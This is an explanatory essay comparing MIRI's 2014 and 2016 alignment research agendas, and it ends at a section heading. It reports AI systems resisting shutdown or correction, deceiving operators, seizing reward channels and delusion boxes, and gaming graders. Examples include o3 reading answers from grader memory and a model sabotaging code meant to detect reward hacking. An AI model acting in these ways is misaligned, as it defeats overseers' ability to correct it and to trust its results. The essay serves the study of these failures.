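# MIRI's 2014 and 2016 research agendas: the alignment problems they listed, what each was meant to prevent, and how the lists differed

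## The two documents and the ideas they assume

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that does research in mathematics and computer science to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For some years its staff mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. In 2013, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded it, the institute changed its name and made technical research its main work. It then laid out that research in two agendas, each of which lists open problems and argues for working on them before anyone builds smarter-than-human machines.

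The first, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, appeared on 23 December 2014. MIRI's announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, lists six supporting papers. They cover models of a world that contains the agent itself (*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*), decision-making (*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*), mathematical statements that the reasoner has not proved or refuted (*Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*), machines that design smarter machines (*Vingean Reflection*), machines that accept correction (*Corrigibility*), and machines that learn what people want (*The Value Learning Problem*).

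On 4 May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that three researchers, half of its team, would spend most of their time for at least a year on advanced AI that resembles the machine learning of the time. It released the second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, on 27 July, and planned to divide its time about equally between the two agendas. To keep them apart, MIRI retitled the first that same month, and the revised text is *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* by Soares and Fallenstein (2014). Both later became book chapters. The 2014 agenda came out in 2017 in a Springer anthology, *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, and the 2016 agenda appeared under the same title (Taylor, 2020) in S. Matthew Liao's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

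### Agents, goals and rewards

In both documents, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of some goal. Calling a system an agent does not imply that it is conscious. Taylor and colleagues say that a system "has goals" when it optimizes an objective function (a formula that scores results) and "has beliefs" about a complex subject when it can make predictions about that subject.

The usual mathematical form of a goal is a utility function U, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent can seldom be sure what an action will lead to, so the standard theory weights each outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an action a is

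EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a. An ideal agent takes the action for which this sum is largest. Suppose that a robot's utility function gives 1 to any outcome with a sandwich in the room and 0 to every other. The expected utility of a plan is then simply the chance that the plan ends with a sandwich.

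In machine learning, a program learns from data, and engineers seldom write all of its behaviour by hand. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled to sort inputs into categories, such as photographs with and without a cat. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system so that it collects more reward over time. Taylor and colleagues reserve "utility function" for a goal about the world as the system models it, whereas a reward reaches the system through its inputs, as a camera image does. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for each sandwich it makes, a robot that seizes the button can collect the full reward without making any sandwiches.

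Soares and Fallenstein use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of "superintelligent": "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or just "aligned", if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. A machine is not aligned if it reliably pursues a bad goal, or if it pursues a good goal only in the situations its makers tested. In a footnote they allow that "the interests of sentient beings" would be a more careful phrase, since they would not want to benefit people at the expense of animals or sentient machines. They also hold that it is not enough for a system to seem aligned, and that its makers need a formal understanding of why their confidence in it is justified. This requirement accounts for much of the mathematics in the 2014 agenda.

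The 2016 agenda is more modest in its aims. Much of it concerns task-directed AI, meaning systems that carry out limited, instructed tasks and do not try to shape the world over the long term. It therefore refers to alignment with the interests of the operators, the people who run the system.

### Omohundro's argument

Both agendas rely on an argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that a machine with a harmless goal is not necessarily harmless, because almost any goal gives an agent reasons to do things the goal itself doesn't mention. The agent has a reason to stop anyone from replacing its goal, because after a replacement it would no longer work towards the current goal, making that goal less likely to be achieved. It has the same reason to prevent its own destruction. It also does better if it wastes less, has more computing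 power and energy, and thinks better. Reasons to do something because it helps with almost any goal are called instrumental incentives.

In an example from a talk by Taylor, published by MIRI as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a robot that walks over and makes a sandwich succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. The remaining 0.1 per cent includes the chance that somebody switches the robot off. If the robot can first make that less likely, its chance of success might rise to 99.9999 per cent, which would raise its expected utility from 0.999 to 0.999999. A robot that maximizes expected utility chooses the second plan, however small the gain and however much the people in the room object, because its utility function gives no weight to their objections.

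Soares and Fallenstein argue that a machine far more capable than this one would by default have an incentive to acquire resources that people are now using. Most goals would therefore put it at odds with people and give it reason to deceive its operators and resist repairs. Taylor and colleagues add that if the programmers learn that the objective is faulty, they will want to change it. A system that can represent this fact has an incentive to hide the fault, which makes it harder to fix mistakes as they come up.

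The argument has unusual exceptions, such as the machine in the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. A more important limit is that it applies only to systems that compare plans by their results, including the results of being switched off or altered. A program that only labels photographs does not do this, and the argument does not settle how closely a trained system resembles an ideal maximizer. Omohundro calls the drives tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Much of the work in the two agendas is a search for ways to counteract them.

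### An oscillator and a cure

Some trouble needs no instrumental incentives at all. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to breed an oscillator instead of designing one. An oscillator is a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates candidates, tests them, and forms new candidates from those that score best. The parts were ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, and each candidate ran as a real circuit, not as a simulation. For frequencies above 60 hertz the score was

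a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 samples, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among those samples, and k is a constant. At 60 hertz or below, the score was a alone. The first term rewards any strong signal, even noise. Layzell included it deliberately because transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance, and without a reward for any signal the search had nothing to build on. The second term rewards a steady frequency close to the target.

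Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They worked as radios, using the printed tracks on the board as an aerial and amplifying signals from laboratory computers. Those signals held steady for the two milliseconds that the test lasted. Even some of the real oscillators depended on odd features of the room, and stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

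Soares and Fallenstein tell this story to show that a search in the real world can exploit things its designers left out of their model. They point out that the algorithm would not have found the radio on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Bird and Layzell's account supports this, but it also reports that the scoring rule rewarded amplified noise, a simpler cause that the retelling omits. (The "motherboard" in the retelling was Layzell's switchboard, not part of a computer.) The case therefore illustrates both an incomplete model and a careless scoring rule. It is not evidence for Omohundro's argument, because the circuits had no plans and did not resist anyone.

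The other stock example is a hypothetical from Taylor and colleagues, in which researchers ask an advanced learning system for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The researchers might approve a plan to rent computers and search broadly through possible remedies. They might well reject a plan to multiply robotic laboratories, which would run experiments quickly but do great damage to the biosphere. They want a cure "without doing anything drastic", but naive attempts to write that condition as an objective function usually turn out to reward something nobody intended. Soares and Fallenstein give a cruder version, in which a system built to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps test subjects.

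Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would not be enough for a clever machine to work out what its makers intended, because it might still pursue the goal they actually gave it. Similarly, people have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasant only for the sake of reproduction, but they still use contraceptives.

### The two lists

Soares and Fallenstein group their problems under three headings. Highly reliable agent design is research on agents that dependably pursue whatever goal they are given. Error tolerance means designing systems so that their makers' mistakes stay limited and correctable. Value specification means getting the intended goal into the system, usually by having the system learn it. The revised text lists fourteen technical problems, eight under the first heading and three under each of the others. It also lists one philosophical problem under value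 specification. Taylor and colleagues list eight problems and assign each to error tolerance, value specification or a mixture of the two.

All of these are research questions, and neither list proves that alignment will fail, or even that it is likely to. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because they thought researchers could make progress on them immediately, and they concede that such early work may turn out to be irrelevant. The entries are also unevenly supported. Some rest on theorems about idealized reasoners, such as Gödel's result that a consistent formal system of sufficient strength cannot prove its own consistency. Others rest on the known behaviour of classifiers, and many rest on thought experiments like the one about the cure.

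The table puts related problems in the same row. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) treats ambiguity identification as the same problem in both agendas and equates domesticity with impact measures. The match between ontology identification and environmental goals is looser. Averting instrumental incentives appears twice because it covers both corrigibility and utility indifference. An ontology is the set of things and properties used to state a goal or a model of the world. An overseer is the person or system that judges an AI's actions.

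| 2014 heading | 2014 problem | 2016 problem | Failure it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable design | Naturalized induction | – | Designers rely on a theory of learning that places the agent outside the world, and so build it for the wrong problem |
| Reliable design | Ontology identification | Generalizable environmental goals | The system satisfies its sensors instead of the goal, or cannot find in its model the things the goal is about |
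| Reliable design | Theory of counterfactuals | – | The system misjudges what its other options would lead to, and chooses badly even with a good goal |
| Reliable design | Logical counterfactuals | – | The system overlooks that an exact copy of it must choose as it does |
| Reliable design | Impossible possibilities | – | The system gives unproved statements probabilities that ignore how the statements bear on one another |
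| Reliable design | Logical priors | – | The system starts from poor probabilities for unproved statements and cannot refine them well |
| Reliable design | Vingean reflection | – | The system creates a smarter successor without a sound way to judge it |
| Reliable design | Löbian obstacle | – | The system cannot justify trust in a successor that reasons as it does, or contradicts itself in trying |
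| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | Averting instrumental incentives | The system deceives its makers or resists correction in order to protect a faulty goal |
| Error tolerance | Utility indifference | Averting instrumental incentives | The system tries to cause or prevent a change of goal that should be its operators' decision |
| Error tolerance | Domesticity | Impact measures | The system does its task with large side effects, such as tearing down nearby houses for materials |
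| Value specification | Multi-level world-models | – | What the system has learned about value loses its meaning when its picture of the world changes |
| Value specification | Ambiguity identification | Inductive ambiguity identification | The system guesses where its training examples leave the answer open, and does not ask |
| Value specification | Operator modeling | – | The system misreads its operators' preferences, or loses hold of them as its model of the operators improves |
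| Value specification | Normative uncertainty (philosophical) | – | The system has no sound way to act where people do not know what is right |
| – | – | Robust human imitation | The system pursues a goal that resembles the intended one but departs from it in some case nobody has examined |
| – | – | Informed oversight | The system does something bad that its overseer cannot detect, such as plagiarizing a novel |
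| – | – | Conservative concepts | The system meets the letter of a request with a freak specimen, such as a minute screwdriver |
| – | – | Mild optimization | The system spends every available resource on improving a result that was already good enough |

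## Goals about the world rather than about sensor readings

Soares and Fallenstein begin the 2014 agenda by asking, before any design work, what would count as an agent doing well in the real world. They wanted a formula that takes any program and scores how well it would achieve a set of goals if somebody ran it. Their model was chess, where Claude Shannon described in 1950 a perfect player that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search that tree, but the description shows what a practical chess program approximates. Formulas of this kind already existed for agents in simplified worlds, and the agenda's first problems come from what the simplifications leave out.

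### Solomonoff, Hutter and a score for intelligence

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff posed a problem of pure prediction. In the version given by Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, an environment prints one bit (a 0 or a 1) per turn, and before each bit the agent states a probability that it will be a 1. The environment may be any computer program at all, or more exactly any Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory. If environment M prints the bit M_t on turn t, and the agent A had given a 1 the probability A_t, then the agent's score on M is

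S_M(A) = Σ_t [ M_t log A_t + (1 − M_t) log(1 − A_t) ]

A perfect predictor scores zero, and confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. The overall score is the sum of the scores on all environments, each weighted by 2^(−⟨M⟩), where ⟨M⟩ is the length of the program M in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count the most.

The ideal solution is Solomonoff induction. The predictor starts with every program, giving each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It discards each program that contradicts a bit it has seen and predicts the next bit from the weights of the remaining programs. Suppose only two programs survive, a 10-bit program that prints a 1 next and a 13-bit program that prints a 0. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives a 1 the probability 8/9. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions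 converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable rule generates the bits.

The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defend it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues it with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 as the next number. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weighting.

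Marcus Hutter extended the problem in 2000 to agents that act. On each turn the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation together with a reward between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V_μ^π

Here π is the agent and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment μ, and V_μ^π is π's expected total reward in μ. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low Υ because it does well in one rather complex environment and badly in nearly all others. Hutter's AIXI has the highest possible Υ. It keeps a Solomonoff-style list of environments, works out the expected reward of every course of action, and takes the first step of the best one. Nobody can run AIXI, since no program computes K, but it describes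 an ideal solution to this problem, as Shannon's tree did for chess.

Soares argues that if real-world agents faced Hutter's problem, building general intelligence would be a matter of approximating AIXI. He gives two reasons why they do not face it.

### An agent inside its own world

AIXI affects its environment only through its actions, and the environment affects AIXI only through what it observes. A real agent, however, is made of the same matter as everything else. Soares illustrates this with the Heating Up game. An agent can take one of ten prizes from a box, or crack a code to open the box and take all ten. Cracking the code requires a lot of computing, which gives off heat, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The outcome therefore depends on how the agent computes its action as well as on which action it sends. No environment in Legg and Hutter's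 set E receives information about how the agent computes, so their measure does not cover the game.

Self-reference makes the problem harder. A Solomonoff predictor works by simulating every candidate world, which requires it to be larger than its environment. If it is limited to short programs that take at most t steps per turn, running them all still takes the predictor more than t steps. Any world that contains the predictor therefore also takes more than t steps, so the predictor excludes it and assigns zero probability to its own existence.

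Naturalized induction is the problem of stating the prediction task for an agent that is part of its environment and computed by it. Soares and Fallenstein ask which environments embed a given agent, how to define a preference for simpler environments within that set, and how to score the agent. None of these questions has an obvious answer. It is hard to say when a world "contains" a given algorithm, and the set must include our own universe, whose physics may differ from what we expect, as it did for the Newtonians. Scoring the agent's predictions requires deciding whether it deserves credit for building a new sensor, or for making its surroundings duller and easier to predict. Any solution will also need a way to reason about a world too large to compute, which the agenda covers under logical uncertainty.

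Several papers from 2025 address parts of this problem. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's method to actions and observations as one long sequence, so the agent also predicts its own behaviour. In an environment that only echoes each action back, there are some sequences of actions for which joint AIXI never properly learns the rule, and the probability it assigns to the full run of correct echoes falls towards zero. When they rescaled the predictions to always sum to 1, joint AIXI did learn every deterministic environment. The failure occurs only when an adversary chooses the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself.

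A more successful line of research uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself. In 2015, researchers at MIRI used one to build a version of AIXI whose possible worlds can include agents like itself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues extend that work in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agent holds beliefs about whole "universes", each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together, and it predicts its own actions along with its observations. They prove that close approximations to such an agent belong to the class of agents the theory covers, which solves the problem of a predictor that gives itself probability zero.

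This theory does not solve naturalized induction. Its "universe" is a probability distribution over sequences of actions and observations, with no physical world in which to locate the agent. Meulemans and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the agent or the environment rewrites the agent's policy, and the reward is still part of what the agent observes. The agents also have unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call the serious limitation of the MIRI version, so the theory still cannot handle the Heating Up game. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) comes closer to representing an agent contained in its world, because it models the environment as a universal computer whose state changes run the agent's algorithm. But it describes the agent by its inputs and outputs, and it provides no way to score goals about the world.

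### Seizing the camera

Soares's other objection to the Legg-Hutter measure would hold even if the agent really were separate from its environment. The measure counts observed reward, so it favours agents that seize the source of the reward, like the robot with the button. If the reward comes whenever smiling faces appear in a video stream, an agent with a high Υ will probably put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. People can punish the agent for tampering, but a capable agent then has reason to behave well only until it can permanently control the reward channel. Better sensors make cheating harder without removing the motive, and the agent does the intended work only if that is the easiest way to get the reward.

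Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made the point more precise with an imaginary device called the delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent's sensors and changes the incoming observations in any way the agent specifies. They asked which of four idealized agents, all modelled on AIXI, would use it.

The reinforcement learner sets the box to deliver the maximum reward on every turn. It will start using the box at the latest when the probability it assigns to the box's existence passes 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects to earn without the box. If r̄ is 0.5, that threshold is two thirds. An agent whose goal is a particular pattern of observations has the box produce that pattern, and an agent that wants to predict its observations correctly has the box produce something monotonous. Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge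 of its environment, does not use the box constantly, because false observations teach it nothing about the world outside. But that agent pursues only knowledge, so it is little help to anyone who wants an agent to do something else. Ring and Orseau argue for most of their results without fully proving them, but the reasoning for the reinforcement learner is short and hard to fault.

The obvious remedy is to define the goal over the agent's model of the world. An agent with such a goal predicts that the photograph will leave the real faces unchanged, so it sees no benefit in using it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this as a remedy for wireheading, in which an agent directly stimulates its own reward. The remedy needs an accurate model, but the essay replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, an agent that mistakes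 a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while drying its hair. That is a fair reply about accuracy, but even a perfectly accurate model can be in terms that nobody knows how to connect with the goal.

### Finding the diamonds

Ontology identification is the problem of finding, inside a model of the world, the things that a goal is about. Soares uses the example of making diamond, a goal chosen to be as clear as possible. The agent's score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. Its world-model, however, is a program together with a record of actions and observations. Nothing in the program is labeled "carbon", so a person or procedure has to find the parts of the computation that represent atoms. The Alignment Forum's *ontology identification* isolates this difficulty by assuming that the diamond-maker has unlimited computing power, a wall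 between it and the world, and no rival agents, and the difficulty remains even then.

A goal about the world becomes harder to specify when the agent's model of the world improves. Suppose the programmers find the atoms in a model based on classical physics, and the agent then discovers quantum mechanics. Atoms are not among the new model's basic objects. Something in it still corresponds to what people call an atom, much as something in atomic physics corresponds to water, but the correspondence is indirect and has many borderline cases. A goal defined by the number of old atoms might now refer to nothing, or to something that merely resembles them in the equations.

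De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried to translate a goal automatically from an old model to a new one. His method looks for a map φ that gives, for each state of the new model, the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to. The new utility of a state s is then the average of the old utilities under that map:

U_new(s) = Σ_o φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

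A good map between two models makes them nearly interchangeable. If one translates a state from the first model into the second, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, the answer should nearly match the first model's prediction. Both models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to be at the right-hand end, but the corridor turns out to have five positions. After ten runs of a simple search, the best map matched each end to its old counterpart and split the middle position almost evenly (0.503 to 0.496) between the two old inner ones. The translated goal gave utility 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everything else, as one would hope.

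De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not practical for large models. The example is also easier than it looks, because the agent's sensors report when it has reached an end of the corridor. The map can therefore match the goal state by its sensor reading. This would not distinguish a diamond from a good imitation that gives the same readings, which is the case where translation matters most.

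The same difficulty arises in the 2014 agenda's plans for machines that learn what people value. If people label examples in the terms of the machine's current world-model, the labels may lose their meaning when the model changes. If they label raw observations instead, the machine must first work out which objects the labels refer to. The problem of multi-level world-models is how to use sense data to build a model with several levels of description, in a form that makes ontology identification possible. Such a model might keep pixels, sandwiches and molecules on separate levels with known links between them, so that a discovery about molecules would not disrupt the concept of a sandwich. The agenda does not propose a method for building one.

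### The sandwich

The 2016 agenda describes this problem in terms closer to machine learning. Under the name "generalizable environmental goals", it lists the problem of making systems that robustly pursue goals about the state of the environment rather than goals defined directly by their sensor readings. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, the operators want a system to put food in a room. They train it with a camera, a scale, and a person who presses a button whenever there is food. All the training data fit the goals "food in the room" and "camera, scale and person all report food" equally well.

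As a possible way forward, they suppose that the system has already learned a world-model with a set of possible states. A person puts a real sandwich in the room, and the operators note which state G the system then believes the world to be in. The system's goal is to bring about a state similar to G. To define "similar", they use a learned representation φ, which boils each complicated state S down to a short list of numbers. The utility of a state is minus its distance from the goal state:

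U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

Success now depends on φ. In state A, the system has put a real sandwich in the room. In state B, it has put a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button. The readings are the same in both states, but they would differ if the system moved the camera, which would show that the picture was only paper. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest training φ to make future observations easy to predict, for any actions the system might take. A φ that does this well has to distinguish A from B, and U can then score A higher.

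This approach fails in state C, where the system has unplugged its camera and scale and connected itself to a delusion box, which simulates a room with a sandwich in it. Whatever the system does next, it will observe what it would have observed in A, so a φ used only to predict future observations need not distinguish C from A. Taylor and colleagues admit that building a virtual world is an odd way to avoid making a sandwich, but they think a system is more likely to do so when the real task is very hard.

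Taylor and colleagues propose to address this by using "slow" features for φ, which change only gradually over time. Just before the system enters the simulation, it is in a state C′ from which it could still turn back and see an empty table. C′ therefore predicts different observations than A does, so φ(C′) should be far from φ(A). Because slow features can change only a little in the single step from C′ to C, φ(C) has to stay near φ(C′), and so far from φ(A).

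The argument works for an agent that enters the simulation in one step. Suppose φ can move by at most δ per step and the agent starts a distance D from φ(A). After one step it is still at least D − δ away. With D = 10 and δ = 1, the simulated sandwich stays at least 9 units from the real one. But an agent could enter gradually, replacing the camera image a few pixels at a time and giving up its means of return one by one. After n steps the guaranteed distance is only D − nδ, which in this example reaches zero after ten steps.

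A stricter limit on how fast φ can change doesn't fix the argument. An honest agent also starts in a room without a sandwich, so φ must be able to change to φ(A) in the time it takes to make one. Any limit loose enough to allow that also allows φ to make the same change while the agent enters a simulation over the same number of steps. And if training only penalizes fast change on average, as the usual methods for slow features do, one rare leap adds little to the penalty. φ might still distinguish A from C, but slowness can't be relied on to ensure that it does. A representation that kept a record of how the system reached its present state might do better. Taylor and colleagues say that the approach needs to be formalized and tested.

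Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard had earlier modified AIXI to learn a utility function over states of the world. Taylor and colleagues point out that the programmers must then supply a format for those states, a starting distribution over possible utility functions, and a model of how observations bear on utility. Tom Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that in some cases an agent can treat its reward as evidence about the utility function instead of maximizing the reward itself. This helps with the last requirement but not the first two.

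### Tampering and reward hacking in trained systems

In machine learning, reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Taylor and colleagues regard the whole problem as a failure to specify suitable environmental goals. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests for this and other faults in small artificial worlds. Each world has a reward that the agent sees and a separate performance score that it doesn't. In one, the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and a bucket over its head makes them all look watered. Standard learning agents learned to use the bucket, which works as a simple delusion box.

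The most direct successor to the sandwich problem is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any plan. Some plans end with the diamond stolen and a picture of it in front of the lens. The model presumably represents the theft somewhere, since it has to predict the video, and the task is to train a "reporter" that uses this representation to answer questions truthfully. But people can supply correct answers only for cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that says what the model represents gives the same answers as one that says what a person watching the video would believe, so training cannot distinguish them. The centre's contest for solutions in early 2022 received 197 proposals and awarded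 32 prizes for promising ideas, but no entry solved the problem.

Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues made a narrower version of this problem measurable in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether some outcome occurred. The measurements can be trusted on the easy examples. On the hard ones, they may all be positive either because the outcome occurred or because something tampered with them, and a detector must tell which. The researchers' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance. This modest result covers only tampering that the researchers had planted.

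By 2025 this problem was appearing without anyone planting it. The evaluation organization METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's model o3 gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, or 30 per cent. On a broader set of software tasks it did so in 8 of 1,087 attempts, under 1 per cent. METR said the rate was probably higher on the research tasks because the model could read the whole scoring program. In one case o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it searched the grader's memory for the correct answer and returned that. When METR later asked o3 ten times whether this behaviour was what the user wanted, it answered no every time. The model could describe the intended goal, but its training had still led it to pursue the score. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI retrieved private grading code from the company's own computers.

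In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also showed more misconduct on unrelated tests. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the other misconduct, though the model still cheated.

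## Decision theory: what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise

An agent with a clear goal and an accurate model of the world still has to choose what to do. The usual method is to work out what would happen under each available action, then take the action with the highest expected utility. But if the agent is a deterministic program, its code and inputs determine the one action it will take. To compare the alternatives, the agent must describe a world in which its program does something the program doesn't do, and the usual method doesn't specify how to do that.

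Soares and Fallenstein list two problems. The first is to find a theory of counterfactuals, a way of working out what would happen under each action that is good enough for a procedure using it to always find the best action for a given agent, environment and set of preferences. The second, narrower problem is logical counterfactuals, which means working out what would follow for other algorithms if a deterministic procedure had chosen differently from how it actually chooses. Those other algorithms might be copies of the procedure or programs that predict it. Soares and Fallenstein fear a capable system with a good goal that still chooses badly whenever others can predict it, even imperfectly. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of programmers who know their system well enough to predict its choices 90 per cent of the time.

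### Playing against a copy

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player cares only about its own score. Now suppose both players are the same deterministic program and both know it.

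Causal decision theory, the academic standard, counts only what an action brings about. In Judea Pearl's version, the agent draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects. It cuts the arrows leading into its own action, sets the action by hand, and recalculates only what lies downstream. The copy's choice is not downstream, so it keeps whatever probability p of cooperating the agent had given it:

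EU(cooperate) = 3p

EU(defect) = 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 4p + 1

Defecting earns p + 1 more points on average than cooperating, whatever p is. Both copies reason this way and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The calculation includes cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, which is impossible for identical programs. Many decision theorists still hold that defecting is rational, because a player does better by defecting whatever the other one does.

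Soares and Fallenstein show that an intelligent causal agent would rewrite itself to fix this problem only before it is copied. At that point, the agent has a reason to turn itself into a cooperator, because the change will carry over to the copy and raise the agent's score from 1 to 3. Once the copy exists, the agent sees no causal link between itself and the copy, so it leaves its code alone. Someone who holds an old copy of the code can therefore still exploit the agent.

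### A copy that matches 98 per cent of the time

The 2014 agenda also asks what to do if the other player does the same thing only 98 per cent of the time. Evidential decision theory has a ready answer. It treats the action as a piece of evidence and takes the expected utility conditional on it:

EU(cooperate) = 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 0 = 2.94

EU(defect) = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08

The conditional expectations don't settle the choice, because they don't depend on why the players match. If the other player runs the same program with an occasional random error, a different choice by the program would affect both players' moves. If the players are instead neighbours from a village where nearly everyone learns the same habits as a child, the expectations could be identical, but defecting would not change how a neighbour grew up.

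Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the danger with a blackmail case. A trading program assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the program perfectly, may send it a letter asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and the program will refuse, and explains all this in the letter. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent pays $100 million to avoid the news of a $150 million loss. But the payment does not affect whether the scandal happened. On average, a program that pays loses about $100.2 million, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

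Conditional expectations also fail when an agent can predict its own action too well. If it can prove that it will defect, then cooperating has probability zero, and an expectation conditional on cooperating is undefined. If it is almost certain to defect, the most likely explanation for cooperating might be that a cosmic ray hit its circuits, and the agent would then be evaluating what happens when it malfunctions. To justify cooperating with the 98 per cent copy, the agent needs to know what the copy would do if the agent's own program gave a different output.

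### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent chooses a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. It picks the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, and then follows it.

Suppose a researcher can release a virus that will cost each side $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day, and will release it only if the agent is going to pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An updateless agent compares whole policies and refuses, because a policy of paying loses $100 million, while a policy of refusing means it is never blackmailed.

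In Dai's theory, the agent also imagines its algorithm giving a different output everywhere it runs, rather than only its own hardware moving differently. Against an exact copy, both players therefore make the same choice. They get 3 points each if they cooperate and 1 point each if they don't, so the agent cooperates out of self-interest.

A precise version of this uses mathematical proof. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, searching for a proof that "if my program outputs this policy, this outcome follows", and adopts the first policy for which it finds one. This requires unlimited computing power, which is acceptable in a definition, but the definition has other faults. In logic, a false statement implies everything. Take a program that always outputs Low, where High would earn 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Since the program provably never outputs Medium, there is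 a valid proof that "if it outputs Medium, it earns 3", and the search may name Medium as the best choice. An agent examining its own program avoids this problem, because a proof that it will not adopt some policy would make it adopt that policy, which is a contradiction. But the example shows that logical implication is different from what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, which is what a decision depends on.

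Being good at prediction can even hurt such an agent. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and if the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid the number of dollars they wrote. A person who knows that the agent will predict their move can write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

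### Cooperation by proof

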